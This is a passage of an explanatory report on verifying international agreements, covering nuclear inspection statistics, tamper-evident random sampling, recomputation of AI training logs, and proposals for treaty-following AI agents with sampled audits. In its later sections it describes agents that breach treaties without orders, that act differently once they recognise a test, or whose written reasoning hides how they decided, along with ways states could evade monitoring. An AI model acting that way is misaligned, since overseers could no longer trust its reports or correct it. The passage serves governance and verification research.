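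1 − (1 − 19/351)^13 ≈ 51%.

This meets the IAEA's 50% goal for such material. By the general rule above, it would deter the operator if the penalty were at least as large as the gain. Inspectors were already visiting such plants up to 17–21 times a year but, according to Boyer and colleagues, had no way to detect this kind of cheating. More visits would have helped only if inspectors also looked for undeclared cylinders at times the operator couldn't predict.

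Even a short warning can help an operator cheat. Operators of centrifuge plants have agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request, and an operator might use that time to disconnect an undeclared cylinder. Boyer and colleagues therefore suggest cameras that the IAEA could switch on when it announces a visit.

In January 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow enrichment plant found modifications that Iran should have reported, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). But surprise visits work only if the state lets inspectors in. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran let inspectors return to almost all the unaffected facilities, but only with advance notice. In November, the head of the IAEA (2025) was still urging Iran to allow access to the affected sites and to its stocks of enriched uranium.

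A right to inspect also deters nobody if states don't expect anyone to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections", but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place. A government that requests one is in effect accusing another of cheating. Selecting states at random avoids this accusation, which makes it easier to inspect those that are probably complying.

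### Choosing a sample that both sides trust

The state and the inspectors can both trust the choice of which records to examine if the state commits to its records with hashes before a random draw that neither side controls. If the inspectors choose instead, the state may suspect them of hunting for secrets, and if the state chooses, they may suspect it of hiding incriminating records.

Karamuk and colleagues built NoCherry, a system for randomly selecting which records a holder must reveal. The holder hashes each record with a secret random number and registers the signed list of hashes with several independent servers. A public beacon issues a new random value every three seconds, and the value issued two rounds after the holder signs the list determines which records are selected. Anyone can then recompute the selection. It is unbiased as long as at least one of the required servers is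 honest and any colluding beacon operators are too few to control the beacon. If the holder does not produce a selected record, inspectors should count that as a failure.

With 1,000 records and a sample of 100, the chances of catching a cheat are as follows.

| False records | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 99.6% |

A cheating holder could register five versions of the list, each with different secret numbers, and show the inspectors only the version with the best draw. With ten false records, this would raise its chance of escaping detection from 35% to 88%. NoCherry therefore lets the parties agree on a name for each audit, and an honest server accepts only one list under that name. The inspectors also query the servers directly to see which list was registered, so the holder can't abandon a bad draw and blame a technical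 failure.

A public draw works well for choosing which sealed records to check, because the holder can't change them after seeing the result. It is riskier for choosing sites, because the state could clear a site before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors can avoid this by adding their own sealed number to the draw, as the owner of the security robot does, and revealing it only when they reach the gate.

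States could also seal declarations of warheads, whose locations they are reluctant to disclose. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a cryptographic escrow for this. A state would commit at the start to a complete declaration of its sites and weapons, then reveal it one part at a time as negotiations progressed. Inspectors could check each part as the state opened it, and the state couldn't change the parts still sealed. The three researchers applied the idea to a possible denuclearisation of North Korea.

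A hash cannot show that a list is complete. Karamuk and colleagues' method guarantees only a fair sample of the records the holder registered, so a state could leave a warhead off the list and pass every check. Inspectors need other evidence, such as satellite images or visits to undeclared sites, to find omitted warheads.

### Recomputing AI work

Some treaties also require inspectors to tell similar objects apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. The paper argues that AI has no comparable test for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. Recomputation can settle the narrower question of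 whether a computer did the work recorded in its log.

Suppose a treaty bans training AI models on certain data. Training processes data in batches and adjusts the model's weights after each one. A country training a model under the treaty saves the weights at regular intervals, records the data, settings and seeds used in between, and publishes hashes of everything as it goes. After the run, a random draw selects some intervals. For each, inspectors load the weights saved at the start, repeat the recorded steps and compare the result with the weights saved at the end. If the country trained on unrecorded data during that interval, the two sets of weights should differ.

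Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the original computation. If the state divided the training run into 10,000 intervals and falsified 1% of them, inspectors who recomputed 300 at random, or 3% of the work, would have a 95% chance of including a false one. To check how a finished model is used, they can sample its logged requests and replies and apply the same seeded checks that customers can use on providers.

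Numerical noise makes the comparison harder in training than in use, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If a rounding difference grew by 1% per step, it would be 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. Inspectors should therefore recompute short intervals, each starting from saved weights, so that differences have little time to grow.

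Inspectors also have to decide how large a difference to accept. As with Token-DiFR, they can base the tolerance on how far honest runs on different machines diverge. A state can hide small changes within a tolerance that is too wide, while one that is too narrow will lead inspectors to accuse honest states. If each interval has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest state would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over 100 intervals. The IAEA typically accepts a false-alarm rate of about 1% when it tests whether nuclear material is missing. To match that over 100 intervals, inspectors checking AI agents would need a rate of about one in 10,000 per interval.

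Inspectors would need no tolerance for numerical differences if they used matched hardware and their software always added numbers in the same order. But they can't simply trust machines that the state has prepared. They could bring their own chips to the state's data centre, which would also let them work without taking the weights away.

Even an exact match cannot reveal work that the state never logged. Inspectors therefore need something like the accounts that the IAEA keeps of nuclear material. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and its logs account for the work of only 9,000, the state has to show that the other 1,000 were idle. Records of electricity use could support or contradict its explanation.

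### What is ready

Physical inspection of data centres is the simplest verification method and the closest to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable" and cites an earlier assessment that found no technological hurdles to periodic visits. But visits take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. The survey also describes a stricter standard that combines short-notice visits with verified hardware, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed this standard considered it not yet feasible.

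Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but that states can often make up for this by giving inspectors more access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, ranging from security features built into chips to whistleblower programmes, so that the others can still work if one fails. Many of the technologies these layers need still have to be built and tested.

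An early agreement would be easier to verify if it limited things inspectors can count, such as chips and data centres. Verifying limits on what models learn or do would depend on recomputation and secure logs, which need more development.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A state could instead build the treaty's limits into its agents. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose agents that obey their state's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Depending on what the states agreed, such an agent might refuse to attack another country's critical infrastructure, support a coup or communicate in hidden codes. It could also have duties to act, such as transferring a promised share of the benefits from AI.

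They worry about agents they call "henchmen", which are loyal to their state but ignore the law. Such an agent might break a treaty to help its state, even without orders. Other governments couldn't easily tell whether officials had ordered the breach, and might assume they had. A state that meant to comply would then struggle to convince other governments of its intent.

Suppose a treaty bans cyberattacks on members' power grids, and an official tells an agent to probe a rival's grid for weaknesses. In one design Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, the agent first looks for clauses the task might breach. It considers how each could apply, and consults related rules or a tribunal's decisions if the text is unclear. It then estimates how likely the task is to breach the treaty, and refuses if that probability exceeds the level of legal risk the treaty allows.

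If the agent samples its reasoning, an official who needs only one "yes" could repeat a borderline request until the agent agreed. With a deterministic agent, the official would have to reword the request. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest storing agents' past legal reasoning to save computation. The stored reasoning could also be used to make a refusal binding on later requests with the same aim, and auditors would see from a log of repeated requests that someone was looking for a way around the refusal.

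It may not matter legally whether an agent broke the treaty by chance or by choice. Under the international rules on state responsibility, a state's intention is in principle irrelevant to whether it has committed a wrongful act. But the rules may not cover AI agents, because the official commentary says an act of the state must involve some human action or omission. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that deploying and instructing an agent could meet this requirement, and recommend that treaties explicitly make states responsible for their agents.

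### How another state could check

If an agent failed to transfer promised technology, the recipient would soon notice. A cyberattack is harder to trace to a particular state's agent, and a breach inside a government's own network could stay hidden for much longer. For such cases, Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest checking that the weights running in a data centre match those of an approved model. Agents could also be required to connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal judgements with those of an independent agent.

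If the server reviewed 1% of an agent's decisions and recognised every breach, it would have about a 10% chance of catching an agent that made ten unlawful decisions. In the inspection game, a penalty of a little over nine times the gain would deter the agent. A single decisive breach would have only a 1% chance of detection, so the penalty would have to be 99 times the gain. The server should therefore review every decision of the most dangerous kinds and sample only the rest.

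Governments may refuse to let a rival see their agents' instructions, which could reveal military plans. Maas and Olasunkanmi answer that constraints inside the agent should reduce the need for intrusive inspections. Inspectors can use a hash to confirm that the weights haven't changed without seeing the weights themselves. Auditing decisions is harder, because someone has to know what the agent was doing. The states could run the audit on a jointly approved machine that reports only whether each decision passed, but both would have to trust that it didn't leak anything else.

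A state could also show inspectors an approved agent and use a different one elsewhere, perhaps through a private company. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that large data centres are hard to hide because of their electricity use and the risk of espionage. This argument works well for training, which takes many chips, but less well for a finished model, since a state can run one harmful agent on far less hardware. Checking the approved agent can't rule out a second one, so other states would still have to trace attacks after they happened.

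Even an approved agent may interpret the treaty in its own state's favour. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored their interests when a treaty had several defensible readings. They suggest that treaties define key terms precisely and set up a tribunal, which could rule on hypothetical cases before any agent faced them. The parties could test each other's agents on these cases until they accepted the answers. States might still withdraw if the tribunal's rulings strayed too far from what they had agreed.

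Such tests judge an agent's conclusions, because its written reasoning may not show how it reached them. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments by Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly described how lawyers identify rules of customary international law but did not follow that method themselves. Tests of conclusions can also mislead, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently afterwards. Maas and Olasunkanmi considered the agents of 2025 too brittle for their proposal, which they intended for more capable ones.

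Outsiders could also try to influence the agents' interpretations. International law requires interpreters to consider how the parties have applied a treaty in practice, so a state could flood the internet with false accounts of that practice. In tests, chatbots have already repeated false stories spread by a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day. Treaty-following agents should therefore accept evidence of state practice only from an authenticated record.

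A team of agents could also breach a treaty even if each agent concluded that its own task was lawful and that any breach was another agent's doing. For example, one agent might map a rival's power grid, another write software to control it, and a third choose when to run the software. A person or an agent has to judge the whole plan before any of them starts, and inspectors who sample decisions have to be able to see which plan each decision served.
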